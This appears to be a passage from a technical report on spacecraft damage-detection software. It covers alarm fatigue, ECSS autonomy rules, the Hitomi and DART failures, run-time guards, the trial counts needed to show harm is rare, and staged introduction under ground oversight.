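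Refilling the loop risked causing a real leak. Controllers had lowered its pressure to limit the supposed leak, which turned some of the ammonia to vapour. To replace the lost liquid, they had to push ammonia that could be as cold as −30 °C towards heat exchangers full of water. If the water had frozen, it could have burst an exchanger. Ungar and colleagues report that the coldest metal in the most exposed exchanger would be above 15 °C according to a computer model, and at 1.8 °C according to a hand calculation. Both estimates were above freezing, so the team used a faster method than the existing refill procedure, which would have taken more than ten days. They had the loop ready to restart four days after the alarm.

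The evacuation was still the right decision. According to NASA's 2018 book, there is a significant chance that it is too late by the time a person can smell ammonia, so q is high even for a short delay. The book also describes a training simulation in which a computer of the same type failed, which kept the automatic alarm from sounding during a leak. The simulated crew smelled the ammonia and raised the alarm by hand, but soon stopped answering calls from the ground.

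Recovery took a long time because the cooling loop had been shut down, not because the crew had moved. Automatically comparing the tank level with the pressure might have prevented the shutdown, but engineers would have had to think of that check before they knew the computer could fail in this way.

### When people stop responding to alarms

Designers of safety alarms usually set the threshold low to avoid missing anything. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that most of the alarms are then false. People who have seen many false alarms may respond more slowly to the next one or ignore it, an effect known as alarm fatigue or "cry wolf".

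Frequent false alarms can lead people to dismiss many correct ones. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter on aviation security research, describes an experiment in which airport screeners searched X-ray images of bags while simulated software drew red frames around possible explosives. The screeners acted on 48% of the alarms when half were real, and on about 30% when 30% were real. One version of the software detected 86% of the explosives but also flagged 20% of harmless bags. Screeners using it dismissed about half of the correct alarms for bare explosives, which are hard to recognise, and so found fewer of them than the software had flagged.

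The screeners dismissed false alarms more often than correct ones, so they weren't ignoring alarms at random. But CASRA recommends that when fewer than half of the alarms are real, screeners be clearly instructed to send every flagged bag for a second search. The station detector's precision is only 9%, so analysts would need a similar rule, such as examining every flagged square at full resolution and comparing it with an older picture before dismissing it.

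False alarms do not always make people ignore a system. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 volunteers looked for mines in sonar images with the help of a detector. When the detector raised more false alarms, volunteers who did not know its false-alarm rate became more inclined to report a mine. Telling volunteers the rate removed this shift and increased their trust in the detector. When false alarms were frequent, volunteers were slightly worse at distinguishing mines from other objects with the detector than without it. However, half of the images contained a mine, so the volunteers had much more reason to believe an alarm than an analyst of station images would.

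Evidence from hospitals is also mixed. In a video study at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), less than 1% of monitor alarms required action and nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time* (2017). Yet CHOP reports that nurses responded to the alarms that did require action in under a minute on average. The number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017).

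*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. It took an extra 128 alarms per hour to delay the response to serious alarms by one second, but fewer than five extra per hour to delay the response to minor alarms by the same amount. But in one survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

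A nurse can often tell from the patient's condition whether an alarm is urgent. An analyst looking at a dark spot on a radiator has far less information, so the airport results are probably the better guide.

### When people stop looking

When a detector rarely raises an alarm, people may assume that an unflagged surface is undamaged. Rare targets are hard to find even without a detector. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also more likely to miss targets when they are rare. In the station example, new damage is rarer than the targets in that experiment, appearing in only 0.1% of squares.

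Filtering the images could therefore help analysts find damage as well as save them time. Damage is almost 90 times as common among the squares the detector flags as on the station as a whole. But nobody would look at the two or three damaged squares it missed.

Analysts who look at every square may still trust the detector too much. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people noticed fewer of an automated system's failures when the system was more reliable. Even with an unreliable system, they did worse than people working manually.

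*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions and gave them a high error rate, so the experiment measures how strongly people follow bad advice rather than how often a real system would mislead them.

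It is less clear whether people lose skill after using a detector for months. The same review cites a study of colonoscopies in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI. But *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in a trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations. Inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% while using it, and 36.3% after the researchers took it away. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods.

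An analyst who spot-checked 1,000 unflagged squares at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding any damage the detector missed. Airport screeners also rarely see what they are looking for, so airports keep them attentive by inserting stored images of weapons and explosives into the X-rays of real bags. Screeners then see a prohibited item in about 2–4% of bags. Adding photographs of known craters to the analysts' queue would likewise keep analysts attentive and measure how many craters they miss.

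## Deciding which responses may run without ground review

Analysts can correct a false alarm only if they see it before the spacecraft acts. An autonomous response is an action the spacecraft takes after a detection without waiting for ground review. Spacecraft already respond to many faults this way, mostly based on simple readings such as voltage, temperature and pressure. Responding to a neural network's detection in an image is riskier, and how much riskier depends mostly on the action.

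### Automatic reactions that spacecraft already have

Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is the set of onboard functions that detect a failure and respond to it. For example, if a heater draws too much current, detection finds that the current exceeds a limit, isolation switches the heater off so that it can't drain the battery, and recovery switches on a spare.

*Space segment operability* (2025) sets out European practice for uncrewed spacecraft. It is a standard from ECSS, a body through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry agree common rules. Under the standard, FDIR should deal with each failure at the lowest level that can handle it, such as a single unit, and pass it up only if that fails, with the ground as the highest level.

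If a failure threatens the whole spacecraft, FDIR can put it into safe mode, a minimal, stable state in which it keeps power and communication and waits for instructions. Under the standard, this may happen only when the failure affects a critical function of the whole system, so a dark spot in a picture of a panel would not be enough. The standard also requires that only the ground start the return to normal operation.

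ECSS also defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission. The inspection examples are illustrations and do not come from the standard:

| Level | Who or what directs operations | Inspection example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The ground, in real time, with limited safety functions on board | An analyst commands each picture |
| E2 | A schedule that the ground wrote in advance | The camera photographs one panel every Monday |
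| E3 | Onboard procedures that respond to events | A detection triggers a close-up |
| E4 | Onboard software that replans to reach a goal | The software reorders a whole survey after finding a mark |

These levels describe how far the ground has to plan ahead, and they are a poor guide to how dangerous a response is. The standard lets an onboard event trigger any command that the ground could send, so saving a picture and firing a thruster could both be E3 responses to the same detection. A separate scale covers what data the spacecraft can store when it loses contact, with essential data at D1 and all data at D2. An inspection spacecraft would need D2 if analysts were to review all its pictures later.

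Several of the standard's rules would suit a damage detector. FDIR must not react to a single sample of a reading, but may use redundant readings or consecutive samples. That works well for a voltage with random glitches, but ten consecutive pictures of the same shadow could all produce the same false alarm. A more useful rule for images requires failure detection to be independent of the functions that normally monitor and control the equipment. The ground must also be able to switch off each autonomous function, and every anomaly report must include the data that caused it, here the picture.

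### When the ground cannot answer in time

A satellite in low orbit can contact a ground station directly only while above that station's horizon. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes a Japanese X-ray observatory that could reach its main station only five times a day. On its last morning, contacts through three stations lasted 11 to 13 minutes each, with gaps of one and a half to just over two and a half hours between them. In the earlier example of a fast leak, waiting for review was worthwhile only if the review took less than about seven minutes.

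Distance adds a delay that more staff cannot remove. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a spacecraft at Mars waits at least twice that for a reply. Contact can also stop for days when the Sun lies between Earth and the spacecraft. ECSS recommends that deep-space missions be able to survive in safe mode for the longest such interruption plus ten days.

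Signals reach the Moon in just over a second, but Albee, Sternberg and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Autonomy for Safe Microgravity Free-Flyer Inspection*, expect the proposed Lunar Gateway and later outposts to spend long periods without a crew. Nobody would be there to notice a crack in a window, as Chen Dong did on Shenzhou-20. But a leak in an empty station can't suffocate anyone, so missing it would usually do less harm.

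An impact could also break the radio link. ECSS requires a spacecraft to stay reachable despite specified outside disturbances, but lists meteorite impacts among the disturbances that designers clearly cannot cover.

### How a wrong estimate destroyed Hitomi

Official investigations of two spacecraft accidents show how an automatic system can turn one wrong estimate into a loss. Neither spacecraft used deep learning, so the accidents are no guide to how often a damage detector would be wrong.

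The Hitomi satellite measured its rotation with gyroscopes, which are fast but drift, and corrected them with a star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's orientation from the stars. After each turn to a new target, the control software briefly overestimated the gyroscopes' error until the star tracker's data brought the estimate down. On 26 March 2016 the star tracker apparently dropped out just after the correction began, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The satellite was pointing steadily, but the software calculated that it was rotating and used the reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels, to counter the rotation. This set the satellite turning at about 21.7 degrees per hour.

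The star tracker was working again within minutes. By then its measurements differed from the software's estimate by more than one degree. The software was set to reject any measurement that differed by that much, so it rejected the data that could have corrected its wrong estimate. A damage system could fail in a similar way if it treated steady pressure as a faulty reading because the detector had already reported a hole.

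Hitomi's Sun sensor could have revealed the problem, but the software did not use it for this check because the sensor measured accurately only over 20 degrees, while the satellite's normal range was 30, and the project did not want needless safe modes to interrupt observations. The designers had also discussed an automatic check for a star tracker that stopped supplying updates, but they left that check to ground operators, who did not receive clear enough instructions.

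As the satellite turned, its wheels stored more and more momentum. The magnetic coils meant to remove it did not work properly because the satellite was in the wrong orientation. Soon after 10:04 am Japanese time, the wheels apparently reached their limit, and the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. The thruster settings were wrong. Someone preparing the settings four weeks earlier had failed to change negative numbers to positive ones, and nobody had run the results through the simulator. JAXA concluded that the thrusters made the satellite spin faster until its solar arrays broke off, at about 10:37.

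The safe mode, which was meant to be the harmless option, destroyed the satellite in about half an hour. So engineers have to test a fallback with the exact settings it will use, including any that operators change after launch. A radio link also doesn't guarantee a useful review. The first contact to show the wrong orientation and low power came almost five hours before the break-up, and two more contacts followed.

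### How DART hit its target

NASA's 2005 DART spacecraft was supposed to approach the MUBLCOM satellite without help from the ground. (It is unrelated to the later DART mission that deliberately struck an asteroid.) Its designers gave it no means of receiving commands because they wanted to demonstrate autonomy. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, controllers saw that it was using too much fuel but could not intervene.

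DART's satellite-navigation receiver gave a velocity reading that was off by about 0.6 metres per second. When the spacecraft's calculated and measured positions differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and restarted from the receiver's data, including the wrong velocity, so the estimate drifted off again. This cycle repeated about every three minutes and caused unnecessary thruster firings each time. The simulator used before launch had assumed a perfect velocity reading, so the problem never appeared in simulation.

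DART was supposed to start measuring its distance to MUBLCOM with a more accurate sensor after flying through an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the sensor supplied only the direction to MUBLCOM. DART steered straight at MUBLCOM without an accurate measurement of its distance.

DART had a collision-avoidance function, which activated 83 seconds before the impact, but it used the same navigation data as the steering. When DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, its software had calculated that the two were 130 metres apart and separating. Both spacecraft survived, but DART met none of its 14 requirements for close operations.

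The chief investigator, Scott Croomes, told reporters that the accident had no single cause, according to SpaceNews. Removing any one of the faults would have prevented it. Two of NASA's recommendations apply directly to damage detection. Collision avoidance should have sensors completely independent of the main navigation sensors, and engineers should analyse parts that work badly as well as parts that stop working. The engineers had considered what would happen if a navigation component failed entirely, but not if it kept supplying slightly wrong numbers. A damage detector in unfamiliar light is likely to fail by continuing to supply slightly wrong results.

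### A proposed ranking of responses

No existing standard ranks responses to damage found in images. The order below is a proposal based on how easily operators could undo each response, what side effects it has and how soon it may be needed:

| Response | Can operators undo it? | What a false detection would cause | Time pressure if the damage is real | Confirmation to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
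| Save and prioritise images | Yes, if the software deletes nothing | Some wasted storage and radio time | Low | None |
| Take another look | Yes | A short delay to other pictures | Low, unless the light is about to change | None, up to a daily limit |
| Switch off one solar string | Yes | A small loss of power | Possibly minutes, if a circuit is overheating | Abnormal current or temperature in that string |
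| Turn the spacecraft | Usually | Interrupted work, spent fuel, and panels or antennas pointing the wrong way | Varies | A second view in different light, with independent checks of orientation and power |
| Close a coolant valve | The valve quickly, the effects slowly | Equipment overheats or has to shut down | High during a leak | Falling pressure and falling coolant level |
| Send an inspector close | Not after a collision | Spent fuel and a risk of causing real damage | Usually low | Ground review |
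| Stop a spacewalk | The crew can't get the time back | Lost work and a hurried return | High if a spacesuit leaks | A decision by crew and controllers, using suit readings |
| Undock or abandon a vehicle | Often not | A crew without a station or a way home | Minutes in a fire or fast leak, often days otherwise | A decision by crew and controllers, using evidence beyond the image |

Saving images without ground review can do harm if the software deletes the rest. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) describes a design for a small satellite that looks for aircraft. Its software immediately overwrites any frame without a detection above the confidence threshold. That suits a satellite with little memory, but nobody could check the overwritten frames for aircraft the network had missed. On a damage survey, the network's detections should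 determine which images are sent first, and the originals should stay in memory until analysts approve their deletion.

Taking another image is safe only if the camera can do it from its current position or from one that engineers have already approved. Moving a robotic arm to a new position near the hull should be treated like sending an inspector close, because either could hit the station. Without the daily limit, a single stain that the detector keeps flagging could use up all the camera's time.

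Switching off one solar string by mistake would reduce a station array's current by only about 1.3%, but ten such mistakes would reduce it by 13%. The software therefore needs a limit on the total power it may switch off, as well as a check on each string. Engineers also have to confirm that switching off a damaged string would help, because some power systems do it by short-circuiting the string, which leaves current flowing through the damaged part.

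Images should play no part in the decision to close a coolant valve. Pressure sensors can reveal a leak whether or not a camera can see the hole, as they did on Soyuz MS-22, and a crater is no reason to shut down the cooling if the pressure is steady. Images can help engineers find the leak afterwards. A false ammonia alarm in 2015 put a cooling loop out of action for days, which is a good reason to require two different readings before closing the valve.

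Turning a spacecraft is better suited to running without ground review than closing a valve, because a small, brief turn is easy to reverse. This applies only to a spacecraft flying alone, and only within strict limits on angle and duration. A large station with docked vehicles should not turn automatically in response to a detection.

During a spacewalk, people are watching and can react within seconds. The software can warn an astronaut that a handrail may have a sharp crater, and the astronaut can avoid it. If a glove is leaking, the suit's readings are a much better reason to go back inside than a picture of the handrail.

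Undocking comes last because doing it by mistake could cause more harm than the damage itself. Even China's careful decision about the cracked Shenzhou-20 window left three astronauts without a safe way home for 11 days. Moving the crew behind a closed hatch is much easier to reverse than leaving, so it is usually the better first response to an uncertain alarm. Crews already have emergency procedures for fires and fast leaks, and they can start them without a damage detector.

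### How a run-time guard works

Even an approved response can go wrong while the spacecraft carries it out. A run-time guard is a simple, separately verified function that can block or replace an action proposed by a less trusted one. For an inspector spacecraft that wants a closer look at a mark, it would work like this:

1. The detector flags the mark, and planning software proposes a movement towards it.
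2. The guard checks whether the movement is on the approved list and whether enough fuel remains.
3. Using its own measurements, the guard calculates whether the inspector could still stop safely if it made the movement.
4. If every check passes, the command goes to the thrusters. If any check fails, the guard blocks it and starts a fallback, such as backing away along a path that engineers have tested.
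5. The guard records the proposal, its measurements and the result for the ground.

The calculation in the third step can be short:

distance needed = v × t + v² ÷ (2a) + e

Here v is the speed towards the station, t is the delay before braking starts, a is the braking deceleration and e is the largest expected error in the measured distance. At 0.25 metres per second, with a delay of one second, a deceleration of 0.02 metres per second squared and an error of 0.1 metres, the inspector needs about 1.9 metres. The guard would therefore allow the movement with 2 metres available. At 0.3 metres per second, the inspector would need almost 2.7 metres, and the guard would block the movement.

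The guard's arithmetic is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly, which they cannot do for a neural network with millions of weights. But the numbers in it must still be correct. If half of the braking force is lost, the slower movement needs about 3.5 metres to stop, and a guard still set for full thrust will allow a movement that ends in a collision.

Albee and colleagues simulated this kind of failure. In their design, an operator picks the points from which a small free-flyer should photograph the station. The free-flyer must stay inside a corridor around the line joining those points (the keep-in zone) and outside rounded shapes, usually ellipsoids, wrapped around the station's modules (the keep-out zones). Planning software recalculates the thrust many times a second to follow the route within these limits.

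In the test, a free-flyer had to follow a 41-metre route past a model of the Lunar Gateway, about 2 metres from the station, and stay within a corridor one metre in radius. With all 12 thrusters working, it strayed from the route by 2.5 centimetres on average. With one thruster failed, it strayed by 6.5 centimetres and needed about 75% more thrust. With four failed, it veered off and hit the station. The average error in that run was 55 centimetres, less than the corridor's radius, so the average alone would not show that the free-flyer had crashed.

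The zones failed to prevent the collision because they were part of the planner, which still assumed 12 working thrusters. A separate guard could compare the commanded acceleration with the measured one, detect the shortfall and start the retreat earlier. The retreat must also work with the remaining thrusters. Stopping may not be enough, since two objects in slightly different orbits drift relative to each other. A better route would let the free-flyer drift clear of the station even if every thruster failed.

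Albee and colleagues suggest wider margins, or software that learns how the damaged free-flyer moves, and leave formal safety guarantees to later work. They also assume that the free-flyer's position estimate is always accurate. DART's software had the wrong distance and the wrong direction of motion, so a guard using the same data would have allowed every movement until the impact.

A guard of this kind can prevent a collision, but it doesn't check whether the damage is real. If the detector classifies a stain as a crater, the guard may allow repeated safe trips to photograph it. Albee and colleagues estimate that a 10-kilogram free-flyer moving at 2 metres per second uses about 100 grams of propellant each time it stops and starts again, so ten such stops would use about a kilogram. The guard may also keep the inspector away from a real hole if the only good view is from inside a keep-out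 zone. Deciding whether a mark is damage still requires better pictures, other sensors or an analyst.

### What has already flown

Dynamic Targeting, developed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), is the clearest flown example of a network changing a spacecraft's behaviour without approval from the ground. It first flew in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a commercial satellite. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes how the satellite tilts forward and photographs the ground up to 500 kilometres ahead. A network identifies clouds in the picture, and software chooses a clear area. The satellite then tilts back and photographs that area as it passes over, or cancels the picture if the whole scene is cloudy. This takes less than 90 seconds. By the end of August 2025, the satellite had completed eight test flights of the system.

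This counts as turning the spacecraft, the fourth response in the ranking, but the network's output only selects from viewing angles that engineers calculated beforehand. If the network mistakes snow for cloud, the satellite loses one picture, with no risk to anything on board, and can usually try again on a later pass. The loss would be permanent only for a short-lived event such as an eruption, which JPL planned to target in later tests.

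Routine use of automatic pointing goes back further. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Japanese satellite GOSAT-2 aims its main instrument away from clouds that another sensor detects. The paper does not specify whether the cloud detection uses a trained network, but the example shows that operators will accept automatic pointing in daily service when mistakes do little harm.

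*Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) found that automatic targeting greatly increased the scientific value of volcanic plume measurements, provided the classifier was good. None of this work involved damage to a spacecraft.

### How much further autonomy should go

Supporters of wider autonomy can point out that requiring ground review for every response is also risky, because a problem can get worse before the ground replies. Hitomi's operators had three contacts in which to notice the problem, and an automatic check of the Sun's direction could have reacted hours earlier. People had also supplied the wrong thruster settings. More automation of the right kind might have saved the satellite.

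Requiring analysts to approve every close-up also leaves them less time for the few marks that could threaten a crew, and they may start approving requests without really looking. This is worse for an empty outpost, which needs frequent inspection and has nobody on board to help. Dynamic Targeting has shown that a small satellite can photograph a scene, run a network and act on the result in little more than a minute, so computing is no longer the obstacle.

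The first objection is that clouds are much more common than new damage. JPL reports that clouds block the view up to two-thirds of the time. At that base rate, if a cloud detector had the same sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.99 as the station detector in the earlier example, about 99.5% of its detections would be correct. When only one square in 1,000 had new damage, just under 9% of the station detector's detections were correct. A network can therefore work well for avoiding clouds even though most damage detections from an equally accurate network would be wrong.

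Automatic responses can also trigger one another. On Hitomi, the attempt to stop a rotation that wasn't happening built up momentum in the reaction wheels. This triggered the safe mode, which fired the misconfigured thrusters. A damage detector in FDIR would be another way to start such a chain, and engineers can't test every combination.

Speed is the best argument for autonomy, but it is a weaker argument when damage is detected from images. Fast leaks and overheating circuits usually show up in pressure, temperature or current readings, and FDIR can react to those without an image. When only a camera can detect the damage, as with a crack in an outer window pane, there are often days to decide how to respond. On the International Space Station, which is in contact with the ground most of the time, there seem to be few cases where an image alone would justify any autonomous response beyond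 saving it and taking another.

This is harder to decide for a spacecraft far from Earth. Suppose its camera shows a possible crack beside the engine two hours before a planned burn, while the Sun is blocking the radio link. Pressure and temperature readings have not changed. If the burn can wait a week, postponing it does little harm, and the software could reasonably do so. If this is the only chance to enter orbit around a planet, canceling the burn because of a false detection would end the mission, but firing the engine with a real crack might end it too. Engineers would have to decide before launch how much evidence of damage would justify canceling the burn.

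## Assembling the evidence before flight and checking the system in service

Before engineers let a spacecraft act on detections without human approval, they need evidence that its actions will rarely do harm. They first define the operating range, meaning the surfaces, distances, lighting and damage sizes for which they expect the system to work. They then collect images that cover this range, measure the detector's performance on them, test the whole chain from image to action, and check that the spacecraft stays safe outside the range. They define the range first because a detection rate means little unless people know which surfaces and lighting it applies to.

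### From an operating range to a tested chain

For a camera that inspects solar arrays, the operating range might look like this. The limits are only an illustration:

| Condition | Limit | How the spacecraft can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Front of one type of solar panel | Camera position and the array's drawings |
| Distance | 5 to 20 metres | Measured distance |
| Viewing angle | Up to 45 degrees off the perpendicular | Positions of camera and array |
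| Sunlight | Sun 20 to 70 degrees above the panel | Calculated direction of the Sun |
| Image quality | Less than 1% of pixels saturated | The picture itself |
| Damage | Marks 5 to 50 mm across | It cannot |

The spacecraft can reject a picture taken from 30 metres, but it cannot enforce the size limit because it cannot measure a hole that the detector missed. The size limit only restricts what operators may conclude. If the detector finds nothing, the panel may still have many holes smaller than 5 mm.

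ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), a guide for European space projects, borrows the aviation term "operational design domain" for such a range. It advises teams to include the worst cases and combinations of difficult conditions, such as a distant panel viewed at an angle under a low Sun. Dividing the range into three distances, three Sun angles and two viewing angles gives 18 combinations to cover. ECSS also recommends scoring important subsets, such as the darkest images, separately because a good average can hide poor results on them.

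Real photographs will rarely fill all 18 combinations before launch. Laboratory photographs can fill some gaps, but the temperature and light differ from those in space. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* describes a network trained on rendered images as a model of a model. The network approximates a simulation that is itself an approximation, so the errors compound. The team should record how many images in each combination show real, laboratory and rendered impacts. ECSS advises using the final test images only once and keeping artificially altered copies out of them.

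The detector's results should include its probability of detection at each damage size, its false alarms, and its performance under distribution shift. They should come from the version that will fly, running on the flight computer.

Even a perfect detector can lead to the wrong action. If one program numbers the solar strings from 0 and another numbers them from 1, the detector can mark the damage correctly and the spacecraft will still switch off the healthy string next to it. To find such faults, ECSS recommends a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each part of the system failed in various ways. A function may not run, may give a wrong result, or may run at the wrong time. It may also receive too much or too little data, or values that are wrong, out of range or in the wrong format. A picture that arrives an hour late, for example, may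 show a string that controllers have already switched off.

In the remaining tests, engineers use inputs outside the operating range, such as black frames, glare, incomplete pictures and unfamiliar panels. They check that the spacecraft takes no action, saves the pictures and alerts the ground. They also have to test the switch to a safe state, because ECSS warns that a system can pass through other unsafe states on the way. Hitomi broke apart after switching to a safe mode with the wrong thruster settings.

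### What the rules require

Many space projects must follow general software rules, but there do not yet seem to be binding rules specifically for machine learning on spacecraft. NASA's software engineering requirements (NASA, 2022) bind its own centres, and contractors only as far as their contracts specify. The requirements expire on 8 March 2027 and do not apply retroactively to older software, such as existing programs for the International Space Station.

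For safety-critical software, NASA forbids any design in which a single software event can set off an identified hazard, so one detection must not be enough to trigger a dangerous response. NASA also requires testers to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, software might switch off a string only if the detector has flagged it, the string is too hot, and the power limit allows it. Testers would then need at least four runs, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time.

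Measuring code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests run, works well for a short safety check but reveals little about a neural network. A network's program consists mostly of multiplication and addition, so processing one picture can run nearly every line without showing whether the weights can recognise a crater. In its AI guidance, NASA accepts that traditional code coverage does not apply and that nobody has a provable way to certify machine learning for safety-critical roles. It recommends keeping AI out of such roles unless the appropriate authority approves a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

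That guidance is not binding, but a project needs formal approval to depart from the 2022 requirements. If the change puts people at risk, NASA requires those people or their official spokesperson to agree to it. On a space station, those people would include the crew.

In Europe, ECSS (2025) revised its general software standard in April 2025. Each project's tailored requirements determine how far the standard applies to it. ECSS acknowledges in its machine learning handbook that its software quality requirements were written for deterministic programs and do not suit learning systems. The handbook is guidance. In August 2026, ECSS's *Space engineering* still listed the November 2024 issue of the handbook. A chart that ECSS (2025) published in November 2025 includes a machine learning standard, apparently still in preparation. An ESA project is meant to help extend the handbook by testing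 verification methods on three uses, including image-based navigation.

The handbook does not cover category A, the most critical of four software categories. This category includes software that could cause a catastrophe, such as loss of life, when no other safeguard exists. A network that could undock a crewed capsule by itself would probably be in category A. Adding a suitable run-time guard in software can move the network to category B, but the guard is then in category A. The strictest testing then applies to the guard, which is much simpler to test than the network.

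For the same reason, ECSS advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". In its example, a network estimates the distance between two spacecraft during an approach, and a conventional filter calculates the limits within which the estimate should fall. If the estimate falls outside those limits, FDIR can ignore the network or start an avoidance manoeuvre.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies aviation AI systems by the role that people keep. Issue 02 of its guidance covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which can take decisions automatically under human oversight (AIN, 2024). A proposed Issue 03, released for comment, adds Level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent. A detector that helps analysts would be Level 1, a spacecraft that acts while controllers supervise would be Level 2, and one that acts while the Sun blocks its radio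 link would be Level 3.

EASA has begun turning its guidance into formal rules. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that the first proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that a second is planned for 2026 to adapt the framework to each branch of aviation. These proposals are not binding and concern aviation rather than spacecraft. The levels are still useful to a space project because they show that evidence gathered with an analyst in charge does not cover unattended operation.

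### How many trials show that harm is rare

Suppose operators will accept fewer than one harmful action in 10,000 decisions. A decision here means one complete run from image to outcome, even if the spacecraft does nothing. If the true rate of harmful actions is p, the chance of getting through n independent decisions without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

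p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no harmful actions. (The 29-flaw test for a 90/95 size uses the same calculation, with p = 0.1.) A test that allows one harmful action takes about 47,000 trials, and one that allows two takes about 63,000. The team has to choose the number of trials beforehand.

A system that only just meets the target, with a true rate of harm of one in 10,000, has a 5% chance of passing the test by completing 30,000 trials without harm. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about one in 285,000.

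The target must also account for how many decisions the system will make in service. The station survey in the earlier example covered 50,000 squares. If each square required a decision, a rate of one harmful action per 10,000 decisions would mean five harmful actions in every survey.

A camera that takes ten frames per second can collect 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but if it spends a minute on each surface, it sees only 50 surfaces. All 600 frames of one surface show the same stains and nearly the same shadows, so a mistake on one frame will probably recur on the others. If the system gets either all the frames of a surface right or all of them wrong, the team has only 50 independent trials. Even if the system makes no mistakes, 50 trials can show only that its error rate is below about 6%.

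For frames that are partly correlated, a common approximation is:

effective trials = frames ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of frames per surface and r is the correlation between errors on two frames of the same surface. With 600 frames per surface and an r of only 0.1, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 490 independent trials. The team cannot estimate r from a test with no errors, so counting each surface once is safer.

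Independent trials accumulate slowly on real spacecraft. The station's US solar arrays have about 625 strings, so even if each string counted as a new trial every month, reaching 30,000 trials would take four years. The trials would also have to cover the full range of operating conditions, because thousands of pictures taken in good light reveal little about how well the detector works when the Sun is low.

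Testing two safeguards separately can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a harmful action requires both a false detection and a misleading current reading, and each occurs in fewer than one decision in 100. If the two errors are independent, they occur together in fewer than one decision in 10,000. About 370 error-free trials of each safeguard would show this with 95% confidence overall. But errors can share a cause. A shadow moving across an array can look like damage and also lower the string's current, so the team has to test both safeguards together in such conditions.

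### Introducing the system in stages

A staged introduction lets the team gather evidence while mistakes can do little harm. The plan below is a proposal:

| Stage | Entry test | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|
| Replay archived images | The images cover the operating range and include no near-copies of training images | Detection misses its target in any part of the range |
| Use it on the ground beside analysts | It meets its targets on a mission that supplied no training images | Analysts find fewer known craters with it than without it |
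| Run it on board with actions disabled | The flight computer gives the same results as the tested version | It proposes a harmful action or disturbs other software |
| Allow reversible actions only | It completes the required trials without proposing harm, and the off switch works in orbit | It exceeds a limit, or operators cannot reverse an action |
| Widen its authority, one action at a time | It has a clean record, and the new action has an approved safety case | It causes harm, or the spacecraft changes in a way the team has not tested |

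NASA's guidance suggests measuring how often people overrule an AI system and how long they spend on the task. Both can be measured once analysts start using the detector. If most of the detector's flags are false but analysts almost never reject one, they have probably stopped checking them.

With actions disabled, analysts can review every action the system proposes, but they cannot observe its effects. If the spacecraft had turned, for example, the next picture would have shown the panel in different light. Simulations and ground tests that carry out the actions are therefore still needed.

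The number of trials needed before the system takes its first reversible actions depends on how serious a mistake would be. If operators accept one unnecessary close-up in 100 decisions, about 300 error-free trials are enough.

Withdrawal returns the system to the previous stage until the team finds the cause. If the team then changes the system, the count of clean trials starts again, because the old trials tested a different version.

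### Checking the system over its service life

A system that passed every test can become less accurate in service. One cause is what ECSS calls data drift, in which the pictures change, perhaps because the camera's sensor wears out or sunlight discolours a radiator's paint. Another is behaviour drift, in which the correct answer for the same picture changes. For instance, if astronauts install a radiator whose coating flakes easily, a patch of missing paint becomes weaker evidence of an impact.

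Counting the detector's flags can reveal some of these changes. If it normally flags ten new marks in a survey and the flags are independent, chance alone would produce 25 or more in fewer than one survey in 10,000. An increase that large could mean new damage, new shadows or a faulty camera. A fall to two or fewer would happen by chance about once in 360 surveys. It also deserves a check, because a dirty lens can hide marks.

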